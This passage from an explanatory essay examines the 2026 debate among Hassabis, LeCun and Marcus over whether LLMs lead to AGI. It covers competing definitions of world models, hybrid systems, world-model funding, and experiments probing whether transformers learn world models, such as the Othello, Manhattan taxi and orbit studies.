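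The praise is revealing, but the argument behind it is weak. Marcus wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Showing this would require keeping the surrounding program fixed and swapping in an older, smaller model, and he reported no such test. His definition of "neurosymbolic" is also very broad. A reader commented that OpenAI had used simple text matching to flag bad output from GPT-3 years earlier. If a few hand-written rules around an LLM make a hybrid, nearly every chatbot ever sold is one, and hardly anyone is following the pure approach that Marcus opposes.

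He had better evidence in a robotics experiment by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, which he described in another April post. They used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to compare a hybrid system, which joined a neural network to a symbolic planner, with vision-language-action models, relatives of LLMs that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. In the puzzle, the player moves a stack of pieces from one place to another, one at a time, without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best vision-language-action model 34%. With four blocks, which none of the systems had seen before, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never finished the puzzle. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

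These large differences support the idea that planning sometimes needs its own machinery. But a puzzle with a few exact rules is close to the ideal case for a symbolic planner, unlike clearing a kitchen table, which has no such rules. Marcus acknowledged that the researchers had built their system for this one purpose, and that the field's real goal is a general system that can work out what each situation requires.

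Marcus leaves open whether the neural half of the hybrid should be an LLM. In the same post, he quoted an earlier essay in which he called LLMs "just one form of deep learning" and suggested that other forms, especially any that "play nicer with symbols", might eventually thrive. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he told a conference in December 2025 that LLMs give people a chance to think about what a world with AGI would be like. A dress rehearsal in that sense contributes experience but may contribute no technology. But he could hardly have been so pleased about Claude Code if he thought that no useful hybrid could contain an LLM.

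Marcus thinks LLMs are not a direct route to AGI, but he hasn't taken a position on whether they will be part of it. His headline attributed a stronger claim to Hassabis than Marcus defends in his more careful writing.

### LeCun's case at Davos

Fortune published its comparison of Hassabis and LeCun the day after Marcus's post. Near the top of *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote that two experts had asserted that LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". That is exactly LeCun's position, but the evidence that Hassabis shares it is weaker. Hassabis said that current systems were nowhere near AGI, that models built exactly like today's wouldn't reach it, and that the field might need one or two more breakthroughs. He listed learning from just a few examples among the gaps. None of this rules out reaching human-level intelligence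 by building on LLMs.

Kahn noted that LeCun "went further" than Hassabis, because LeCun said LLMs would never achieve humanlike intelligence and called for a completely different approach. "Further" fits their difference over whether anything is missing, which is one of degree, but they flatly disagree about whether LLMs belong in the finished system. Hassabis named LeCun that week as someone he disagreed with.

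LeCun had left Meta, where he led AI research, in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He made his case at Davos in a conversation with Marc Pollefeys, a computer-vision researcher at ETH Zurich, which Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) summarizes. He first claimed that LLMs succeed because language is easy. Text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and people have already given them meaning. The set of tokens is also finite, so a model can assign a probability to every one that might come next. Data from cameras and other sensors is continuous and noisy, and nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video.

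LeCun said that he had tried for fifteen years to train the same kind of model to predict video, and that it had consistently failed on natural footage. He asked the audience to imagine a camera that turns partway round the room and stops, and a model that has to continue the video. Nothing in the footage shows what the people out of view look like, so a model that has to predict every pixel will produce either a blurry average of the possibilities or a good-looking picture that gets the underlying motion wrong. LeCun concluded that intelligence requires ignoring details that nobody can predict, so his own systems predict an abstract summary of the scene.

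Pollefeys objected that predicting pixels can work for narrow tasks in which a robot handles objects from a known starting position. LeCun answered that there was "absolutely no way in hell". Pollefeys's point seems reasonable for a factory arm that does only one job, and LeCun could have conceded it without much weakening his argument, which was about general intelligence.

He also argued from the amount of data available. Stellar Moments reports that his latest model learned from about a hundred years of video, or between 10^15 and 10^16 bytes, which is roughly what people upload to YouTube in a day. The largest LLMs train on about 10^14 bytes of text, so the video is ten to a hundred times larger. But he also argues that an intelligent system should discard most of the detail in a video, and if so, counting bytes exaggerates how much there is to learn from it. The comparison still shows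 that plenty of data about the physical world remains to be used.

The last part of the argument is about action. Kahn quotes LeCun as saying that he couldn't imagine building agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. LeCun gave the example of planning a trip from New York to Paris. A traveller decides to fly, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to walk to the lift, without planning the whole trip as a sequence of muscle movements. Each level of the plan requires predictions over a different stretch of time and in different detail. LeCun called this kind of planning a completely unsolved problem in AI. According to a second Stellar Moments summary, he called agents built on LLMs "a recipe for disaster" at another Davos session.

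LeCun's argument is stronger for robots than for software. He pointed out that there are systems that can pass the bar exam but still no domestic robots or cars that drive themselves everywhere, and that companies plan their humanoid robots' acrobatics in advance. In software, Claude Code, an agent with an LLM inside it, impressed even Marcus. One reason for the difference may be that a coding agent can often run a program, see what went wrong and undo it, so it can get by with poorer predictions than a robot carrying a full glass. LeCun could reply that many digital actions, such as sending an email or deleting a customer's records, are also hard to undo, and his warning has more force there.

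Hassabis could accept everything LeCun said about text, because he doesn't propose to reach AGI by training on text alone. The criticism of pixel prediction is a stronger objection to his position, because he regards Veo as a stepping stone. Both men want world models but disagree about how to build them.

They also differ on dates. In an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun called the idea that LLMs would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He added that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Hassabis had given even odds of AGI itself by 2030. Like the others, LeCun has a commercial interest here, since AMI Labs had recently raised more than $1 billion to build the alternative.

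### What Marcus could fairly claim

A defender of Marcus could say that a dead end is just a road that stops short of the destination. Calling LLMs a dead end would then mean that nobody will reach AGI by scaling them alone, a view Hassabis leaned towards. He leaned furthest that way in his interview with Kantrowitz, which came out on 23 January, the day after Marcus's post and too late for Marcus to cite in it.

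This defence works reasonably well for the phrase but poorly for the headline. "Dead end" implies having to turn back, but Hassabis wants to continue with the current approach and extend it. In his answer to Chang, he had already considered the weaker reading and still rejected "dead end". He also gives scaling roughly an even chance, so he has not joined Marcus, who wrote a year earlier that it had failed.

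Marcus could fairly have claimed that Hassabis agreed with him that something was probably missing. This agreement was less significant than it sounds, since Altman holds a milder version of the same view. Marcus had a stronger case on hybrid systems, since Hassabis had told Kantrowitz he was very interested in them. Marcus counts AlphaEvolve as neurosymbolic, along with AlphaFold and two of DeepMind's mathematics programs. The headline "Hassabis is open to hybrid systems" would have been accurate, though not breaking news.

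Even so, people who doubt scaling disagree about what to add. According to Scientific American, LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Nature that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element was "probably a mistake". Sutton is known for the "bitter lesson", his argument that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Hassabis's list doesn't settle the matter in Marcus's favour either. Symbolic methods might well help with long-term planning, but it is hard to see how they would let a model keep learning after its release.

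## What each side means by a world model

Hassabis, LeCun and Marcus all want AI systems to have world models, but each would build something different. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose company World Labs also builds them, has called "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", according to Fortune (2026). Experts told Tech Brew (2025) that the term was vague and the idea wasn't new.

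When someone pushes a glass standing near the edge of a table, for example, the kinds of world model differ in what information they store about the glass and what they predict, so they also fail differently.

### Transition models

The most exact definition comes from reinforcement learning, where a world model is a transition model, written P(s′ | s, a). This is the probability that the world will next be in state s′, given that it is now in state s and the program takes action a. The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For the glass, the state might be its position, its speed and how full it is, and the action a push of a certain force. The model might give a 90% chance that the glass slides two centimetres and stops, and a 10% chance that it goes over the edge.

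When engineers know the rules exactly, as they do for chess, they can write the transition model by hand. Otherwise they record many examples of a state, an action and the state that followed, and adjust the model's parameters until it gives high probabilities to what happened. A program can then plan by applying the model repeatedly, starting each prediction from the previous predicted state, and choosing the actions with the best expected result. Researchers can test the model by comparing its probabilities with how often things happen. If it gives certain pushes a 10% chance of sending a glass over the edge and half of them do, the model is inaccurate, and a robot that relies on it will break many glasses.

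This definition applies outside physics too, since a state could be a chess position or a bank balance. It doesn't specify how a program gets from raw camera images to a state, and Hassabis, LeCun and Marcus answer that question differently.

### Simulators and video models

Google DeepMind mostly works with the images themselves. Its video generator, Veo, is a diffusion model. Engineers add random noise to real clips and train a network to remove it, guided by a written description. To make a new clip, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Veo keeps no list of the objects in a scene, and whatever it has learned about glass and gravity is spread across its parameters. Given a description of a glass falling off a table, it generates the whole clip, including the push that makes the glass fall. Veo has no separate input for actions, so a user can't make the push harder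 partway through.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that a model which can generate a realistic scene is "sort of a model of the physical world", because generating something is one way to show that one understands it. He added that the results look right to the human eye but their physics is not completely accurate. For example, a glass that falls from a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.39 seconds, or roughly nine frames of video at 24 frames a second. If the fall took fifteen frames, many viewers would notice only that the clip was slightly slow, but gravity in the scene would be about as weak as on Mars. A robot that used the clip to plan how to catch a real glass would close its hand too late.

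Genie, Google DeepMind's interactive simulator, adds actions as an input. The first version, from early 2024, learned from video without any record of the players' actions, as gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026) describes. During training, the network compared successive frames and sorted the changes between them into a small number of types, which then served as controls. Genie 3, the version Google had when Hassabis spoke in January, generates its world frame by frame at 24 frames a second, according to nanxingw's *The World Models Race · 2026*. Each new frame depends on the earlier frames and the user's latest action. Genie is therefore close to a transition model that uses recent images in place of the state.

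This substitution creates a weakness. Suppose the user pushes the glass, sees it shatter, walks into the next room and comes back. If the model can no longer draw on the frames that showed the broken glass, it may show a clean floor or the glass back on the table. The simulation would then have failed, even if each frame looked perfect.

### LeCun's abstract states

LeCun's objection to predicting pixels also applies to the glass, which can shatter in countless ways. Diffusion models avoid the blurry average he warned about because they generate one possible outcome at a time. But they still have to generate every splinter, and a robot deciding whether to push the glass doesn't need that detail.

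His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, E(x). It does the same with a later scene y. A second network, the predictor F, takes E(x) and an action a and tries to produce E(y). Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

‖F(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The encoder can lower this error by leaving out unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of the broken glass. It could also lower the error to zero by turning every scene into the same numbers, which would be useless. Engineers have to prevent that, for example by adding a penalty when the numbers vary too little between scenes.

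For the glass, a good encoder would store the equivalent of "upright, near the edge", and the predictor would produce the equivalent of "broken, on the floor". Both would be stored as numbers rather than words or a picture, so a failure is harder to spot than in Genie. One test is to train a small extra network to read the glass's position from the encoder's numbers. If it can't, the encoder has probably discarded information that matters. A more practical test is to count how many things a robot breaks when it uses the model to clear the table.

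According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), preprints from late May by researchers close to LeCun supported the theory behind JEPA but also found that current models were brittle. Quanta Magazine described LeCun's disagreement with Google DeepMind as being about where a world model comes from. DeepMind and OpenAI expect one to form inside a network that trains on enough video, simulations and other data, whereas LeCun thinks it needs an architecture designed for the purpose.

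### Marcus's persistent records

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, an essay from June 2025, Marcus wrote that a world model is a "persistent, stable, updatable" internal record of the things in some part of the world, which a system should ideally keep current. In one of his examples, an ant searching for food keeps a running record of its location so it can walk straight back to the nest. Most of his other examples are not physical: a chess program's record of which piece is on which square, a customer database, and what a reader remembers about the characters in a children's story and why one of them is slapping his pockets.

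A program of this kind would record that the glass is on the table near the edge, is full of water, and belongs to Anna. After the push, it would apply the rules that unsupported objects fall and that glass usually breaks on a hard floor, then update the record to show the glass in pieces and the water on the floor. It might also predict that Anna will be annoyed, which a model of falling objects wouldn't do. It wouldn't produce a picture, and without a physics engine (the part of a video game that calculates how things move) it couldn't work out where the pieces land. It would have failed if, a minute later, it put the water back in the glass or changed the owner for no reason.

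Creating such records is much harder than keeping them. Marcus calls them cognitive models in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), which discusses CYC, a decades-long project to write common sense down in logical form. CYC could draw sensible conclusions about what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* believed at each point in the plot, but only after people had encoded the plot by hand. Marcus wrote that deriving the model automatically from text or video was so hard that most researchers worked on other things. He said that even recognising from an image that a glass is near the edge of a table was somewhat beyond the methods of 2020. His theory explains well what a world model should contain, but is much weaker on how a machine could acquire one.

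Marcus's definition and the one from reinforcement learning may be closer than they look. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he discussed a DeepMind paper that treats a world model as a function for predicting the next state. His intuition was that such functions won't be enough for AGI, because he wants representations of particular things and their properties. But he conceded that the definition might cover any sort of model if "state" is defined broadly enough. A list of facts about the glass can be a state, but Marcus also requires that a person or another program be able to find the glass in it.

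The systems Hassabis is proudest of do badly by that standard. In the same essay, Marcus criticises Veo 3, then among the best video generators, for being too loosely connected to the real world. The essay opens with a generated clip in which a chess player moves his opponent's pawn sideways. Seven months later, Marcus welcomed Hassabis's remarks as support for world models, although the approach Hassabis was recommending included Veo, which Marcus had used as an example of what happens without a world model.

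### Why Marcus wants a hybrid

Marcus thinks neural networks need help from symbols because of how the networks generalise. In the 2020 paper he illustrated this with a very simple network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers. The training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0. The network learns to copy these, such as 1010 and 0100, and also does well on even numbers that weren't in the training set. Given 1111, it typically outputs 1110, because it has in effect learned each digit separately and learned to output 0 for the last one. A person would notice after a few examples that the output always equals the input, and would apply that rule to the last digit too.

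Ordinary computer code doesn't have this problem. A programmer who writes y = x has covered every value of x, including values the program has never processed. In Marcus's terms, the code performs an operation on a variable, and a neural network without such operations has to approximate the rule from examples. But such code learns nothing by itself. Marcus therefore wants a hybrid in which neural networks learn and symbols represent whatever has to hold in every case. Marketplace (2025) reported that he wants people to program some of the rules of the world into the system.

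The copying example is weaker evidence than it might seem, because engineers can fix the fault by making a network use the same parameters for every digit. The transformers inside LLMs already do something like this for every position in a text. Marcus accepts that this particular case can be fixed in many ways, but his wider claim is that networks fail in unexpected ways outside the range of their training data. He had a better example of that from DeepMind, whose program DQN learned to play the Atari game Breakout at a superhuman level without any explicit record of the paddle, the ball or the bricks. When other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, programs of this type played drastically worse, whereas a person who knows what a paddle is for would adjust almost at once.

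Stockfish, the leading chess program, is a successful hybrid. It uses a neural network to evaluate positions, and conventional code to track the board, generate the possible moves and search through them. Marcus described AlphaGo similarly in 2020, as a merger of neural networks with a symbolic search tree, and added that the networks play worse alone.

Hassabis agrees about AlphaGo. He cited it and AlphaFold to Kantrowitz as examples of hybrids, and counted both among his company's most important work. AlphaGo's search applies the rules of Go to a stored board, so it contains an exact transition model and the kind of persistent record that Marcus asks for. Programmers could supply both because Go has only a few rules. AlphaFold is a hybrid in a looser sense. It has no search tree, but its designers built much knowledge of protein geometry and evolution into the network.

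Hassabis and Marcus disagree about how much people should write in by hand. When Kantrowitz asked about hard-coded AGI, Hassabis first answered "No", then said it depended on the amount of hard-coding, and he called learning "synonymous with intelligence". DeepMind's later game programs relied increasingly on learning. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games, and MuZero had to learn its own model of a game's dynamics because its designers left the rules out of its planning. Marcus was unimpressed by MuZero in a 2020 footnote because systems like it transferred poorly to new situations. Still, MuZero shows that a program can learn a transition model good enough for planning, at least in a closed world like a board game. Nobody can write out all the rules of a kitchen, so a household robot will probably have to learn most of its model too, even if Marcus is right that some rules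 should be built in.

### "The next pitch to VCs"

A reader commenting on Marcus's January post called world models "just the next pitch to VCs" (venture capitalists). The remark is sometimes attributed to Marcus himself, but his post recommends world models. The same reader also dismissed Marcus's neurosymbolic hybrids.

Marcus has made a narrower complaint about hype in this area. In May 2026, LeCun predicted that a general method for training hierarchical world models, which plan at several levels of detail, would exist within a year to eighteen months. Marcus replied on social media that this was wrong and that LeCun was "back on the hype train". He was objecting to a forecast, and even someone who believes strongly in world models could think LeCun's date is too early.

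The reader charges that companies are using the term to raise money and that there has been "no substantive conceptual progress" behind it. Two funding rounds support the first claim. World Labs raised $1 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of nearly $5 billion, according to siliconsandstudio's *Right Once Drift Wrong*, and LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion a few weeks later. Robo Rhythms' *Yann LeCun Raised $1B Saying the AI Industry Got It Wrong* calls AMI's round the largest seed round, or first major investment, ever raised by a European start-up. Investors valued AMI at $3.5 billion before their investment, so they received a little under a quarter of the company. Neither company had a mature product to sell.

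AMI's chief executive, Alex LeBrun, who had just raised a billion dollars for world models, made a point similar to the reader's. He predicted that "world models" would be the next buzzword and that within six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding".

Six months later, AMI still had little to show in public. At a conference in September, its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said that the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss its product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). Even a firm that supplies data to companies in the field knew little about how those companies would use it. Begeek's *World models* (2026) suggested that the silence was strategic, since revealing a market early invites competitors. That's plausible, but a company with nothing to sell would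 also have reason to keep quiet.

World Labs had shown more, including Marble, a product that turns text or an image into a 3D scene that users can download and edit. On 1 September the company introduced Atlas, a model trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. According to World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), the model can generate up to a minute of video along a chosen camera path and reconstruct a real place in 3D from as little as one photograph. Once a scene exists as 3D geometry, the glass stays where it was when the camera turns away, which is persistence in Marcus's sense, but geometry alone won't make the glass fall when someone pushes it.

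World-model developers can pursue scaling too. World Labs, which investors see as an alternative to LLMs, reports that its Atlas model improves with more training computation, and it expects the trend to continue.

Later that month AMD agreed to buy World Labs. Oreskovic (2026) reported a price of $8.2 billion in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, well over one and a half times the February valuation. Dina (2026) reported in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'* that AMD is paying in its own shares, and World Labs (2026) expected the deal to close by the end of the year. The sale shows that the pitch worked, but it is much weaker evidence about the science, because AMD competes with Nvidia to sell AI chips and gains from any new type of model that needs a lot of them.

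Google doesn't need venture capital, so its work is a better test of whether the term "world model" refers to anything real. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a new version of Genie on 27 October, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human movement. Three weeks later, Google opened it to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, as Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available*. Members of the public could then try it, though mainly to explore invented worlds.

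Genie 4 still has trouble staying consistent, and longer sessions produce noticeable visual faults, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026). Any model that builds each prediction on the one before faces this problem. If every frame had a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a lasting error, a model running at 24 frames a second would have about a 24% chance of getting through a minute without one.

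Google's remedy is to run Gemini models in the background to plan ahead and keep the simulation consistent. This is an early example of the convergence between world models and LLMs that Hassabis had predicted on CNBC. It also partly supports Marcus's view that images alone aren't enough to keep track of a world, although Google used another neural network where he would have preferred symbols.

The second part of the charge is therefore too strong. Much of the theory is old, as Marcus stresses. Alan Turing designed a chess program around an updatable model of the board in the late 1940s. But learning a controllable world from unlabelled video was a new idea as well as an engineering achievement. In late 2026, researchers lacked evidence that these systems predict the real world accurately enough for a robot to depend on them.

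### The argument about bodies

The reader's deeper objection was about embodiment, which means having a body and acting through it. The reader argued that nobody knows how to model it, so nobody can build a world model that works like a human's, and called simulating bodies in video games "a farce". For example, a video of a hand lifting a wet glass shows where the fingers are but not how hard they press. People learn how hard to press by holding glasses and sometimes dropping them.

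One of several readers who replied below Marcus's post agreed that people and animals learn about the world by predicting what will happen when they act, comparing the prediction with the result and correcting themselves. This reader thought picking out the relevant facts was a hard, unsolved problem, but saw no reason to call it hopeless. A robot with touch sensors can go through the same cycle, so on this view embodiment is a reason to collect different data.

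Another reader pointed to the Thousand Brains Project, whose software, Monty, recognises objects by combining sensing with movement. The project is a serious attempt to account for the role of the body. Monty supposedly uses 57 million times less energy than training an LLM, but that figure means very little because recognising objects and training an LLM are such different tasks.

A third reply, elsewhere in the discussion, answers the objection more directly. This reader wrote that a fluid simulator understands fluids well enough because it can predict their properties. A planner needs correct predictions, whether or not the model behind them resembles a human's.

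Simulated bodies have also been more useful than "farce" suggests. In 2019 OpenAI trained a neural network in simulation to control a robotic hand, and the real hand solved a Rubik's cube, although it often dropped it. Marcus cites the project in his 2020 paper as another hybrid, because a conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn.

In the same paper, Marcus noted that blind children develop rich internal models of the world without visual input, so the video in Hassabis's plans can't be essential. But blind children do touch things and move around, so Marcus's point fits the embodiment argument well. The embodiment argument is hardest to answer under Hassabis's own definition of AGI, which includes the bodily control of an elite athlete. The many tennis videos on YouTube don't record what the player feels through the racket.

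## Do language models lack world models?

Hassabis, LeCun and Marcus want different kinds of world model, but they share the premise that today's language models lack a good one. Researchers have tested that premise since 2022, mostly in small artificial worlds such as board games and street maps. They know exactly what a correct model of such a world would contain, so they can check a network against it.

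Researchers can look for a record of the world in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from each input. They can also check whether the network's answers all fit one consistent world. A program that gives directions, for example, should treat a street corner as the same corner whichever route leads there. Or they can train the network briefly on a new task that depends on the same world and see whether it uses what it learned before. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network.

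### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. So a disc's colour can depend on much of the game so far, and a list of moves doesn't include it.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, because the four central squares are full from the start. They gave the network no information about the board, which squares were neighbours, or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network.

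The network could have memorised the games. To check, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one opening move, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That network still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

To look for the board in the activations, they next trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the activations as input and predicts whether each square is empty, black or white. At the best layer the probe misclassified 1.7% of the squares, while the same kind of probe misclassified about 25% when given activations from an untrained network. The comparison matters because a probe also learns, and might work out part of the board from any numbers that preserve the list of moves.

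An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish its calculation. If the network used the information, it should now choose the moves that were legal on the altered board. It did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had made no difference. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have learned from an example.

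A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had failed to find the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why. The network stores discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained to predict those labels finds the board easily.

This is good evidence that training on the next token can produce a world model in at least one sense. The stored board resembles the records Marcus asks for, since a probe can find each disc in it. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes such a record of the current state from a transition model, and the Othello experiments mainly show that the model has the record.

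Researchers have found similar records in networks trained on chess, and some in real language models. *From Tokens to States* (2026) cites work showing that Llama-2, an LLM from Meta, encodes geographic space and calendar time in a form a linear probe can read. Predicting physical events, such as what happens to a glass when someone pushes it, would take much more than this.

### The taxi routes

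Making legal moves is a weaker sign of understanding than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, gave the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each a thousand rows high. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

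In their main experiment, they took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections, and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

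The network trained on shortest routes did well on the usual measures. For pairs of places it hadn't seen together, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all its turns were legal, and a probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time.

The researchers then tested whether the network had a coherent map. They picked two different routes to the same intersection, with the same final destination. A driver with a map would accept the same onward routes in both cases. The researchers sampled onward routes that the network rated as possible after one approach, and checked whether it also rated them as possible after the other. It was consistent for only 10% of the combinations of intersection and destination, compared with 50% for the network trained on random wanderings.

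This test is strict. One disagreement among 30 sampled routes counts as a failure, so a score of 10% doesn't mean that 90% of the map was wrong. The detours are better evidence because they show how the incoherence affects navigation. A driver who knew the city would have found another way, but when the researchers replaced 1% of the network's turns with other legal turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to below 70%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell below 10%.

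The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied. For the random-wandering network, the map needed streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. To rule out occasional mistakes as the cause, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

The Othello and taxi studies have compatible results, though people often cite the first as evidence for world models and the second as evidence against them. Vafa and colleagues also ran their consistency test on Li's Othello networks. The network trained on random games scored 98%, while one trained on games from human championships scored zero and broke down under detours, as the taxi network had.

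The training data probably explains this. Experts avoid most of the legal moves, and taxis on the shortest route avoid most of the odd ways of reaching a corner, so a network trained on their choices is exposed to only a narrow part of its world. The network trained on random wandering handled detours far better, and 97% of its routes were still valid when half its turns were replaced at random. But the random data sets were also much larger, so the experiments don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

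A later retest, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), found a further cause. It used a network with 48 layers instead of 12 and reported substantial gains from the extra depth. It also avoided test routes that needed longer planning than the training routes did, because a network that plans badly can appear to have a bad map. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, since two of the three networks in the original study already had 48 layers.

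Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged further clues consistently in only 21% of cases. GPT-4 is several generations old, but the result shows that a model can get a perfect score on a benchmark and still be inconsistent in ways the benchmark doesn't measure.

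### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network could go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to discovering the law that explains them, as Newton did. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton explained those ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The same law also explains falling apples and tides.

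The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using a small number of correct answers as examples. If it had learned Newton's mechanics while predicting orbits, this new task should have been easy.

The model predicted forces poorly. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, and the program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance between the planet and its sun. When the forces came from a much simpler method that was given the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time.

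In the same study, training on Othello moves helped a transformer learn a different task. It identified which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without that training. But when the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the whole board, the results often contained errors and still implied the right set of legal moves. The networks seem to have kept roughly as much information about the board as their original task required.

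That may explain the orbits too. A network can extend an ellipse without representing force, and its training did not penalize this. The shortcut would fail if, say, a second star passed through the system.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how the original study had presented the data. The study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. The network began training with no information about which bins were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to find an inverse-square law.

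Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors didn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses. To get from there to forces, they let it see only the last few positions. In Newton's mechanics, that is enough. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and M is the mass of the sun, the position a short time Δt later is approximately

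r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the sun's pull. A network whose input doesn't cover the whole orbit can't fit an ellipse to it, so it has to learn the pull, and Liu and colleagues found that it did.

So transformers can learn Newtonian forces, and the 2025 result doesn't show a limit of the architecture. It does show that a network can predict accurately without finding the underlying law. Marcus could also find some support in the remedy. Although nobody wrote the law of gravity into the network, the people who restricted its access to the past already knew that the past didn't matter.

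The 2025 study included a small test of three LLMs: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, labelled only as an "outcome", and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text, so they evidently failed to recognise that it applied. But the test covered just five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three.

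### Tests of current models

Most of these networks were tiny by today's standards and learned a single task from scratch. They show what next-token training can produce and how it can go wrong, but they are weak evidence about frontier models, which have learned from physics textbooks, code and millions of pictures. Companies usually keep the parameters of frontier models private, so outside researchers can't read the models' activations or retrain them freely. They mostly have to judge the models by their answers, and a correct answer doesn't show what kind of representation produced it.

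One way to avoid this problem is to ask for the entire state of a world. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLMs a grid of about 250 cells, exact rules and a list of events, such as "move this object until something blocks it". Each model had to write out the final grid without tools and get every cell right. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64.

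An accumulation of small errors would be enough to cause this apparent collapse. A model that handled each event correctly 97% of the time would get through 64 of them about 14% of the time. The model therefore seems to understand the rules well but apply them a little unreliably. That unreliability is still a serious fault in a long plan, and it is close to the problem Marcus has in mind when he asks for records that persist.

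Models do much better when they can write the record down. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, so the games test whether they can build a new world model quickly. People could solve all of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

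That gap closed within months, at least on the public games. *Tycho* (2026) cites a July project report in which frontier models reached about 99% on those games with a harness, a program that surrounds the model and organises its work. The harness, described in *Schema* (2026), relies on program induction, in which the system uses its observations to infer a program that behaves like the game. According to *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), people needed an average of 95 more actions to finish a level after recognising its main mechanisms, while LLMs with harnesses needed 49.

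This is the strongest recent evidence against a flat claim that LLMs can't form world models. A program that reproduces a game is an explicit transition model. A sceptic could say that the world model belongs to the program, not the LLM, and Marcus might well call the combination neurosymbolic. But nobody had to write the rules of each game by hand. The need for hand-written rules was the great weakness of older symbolic projects such as CYC.

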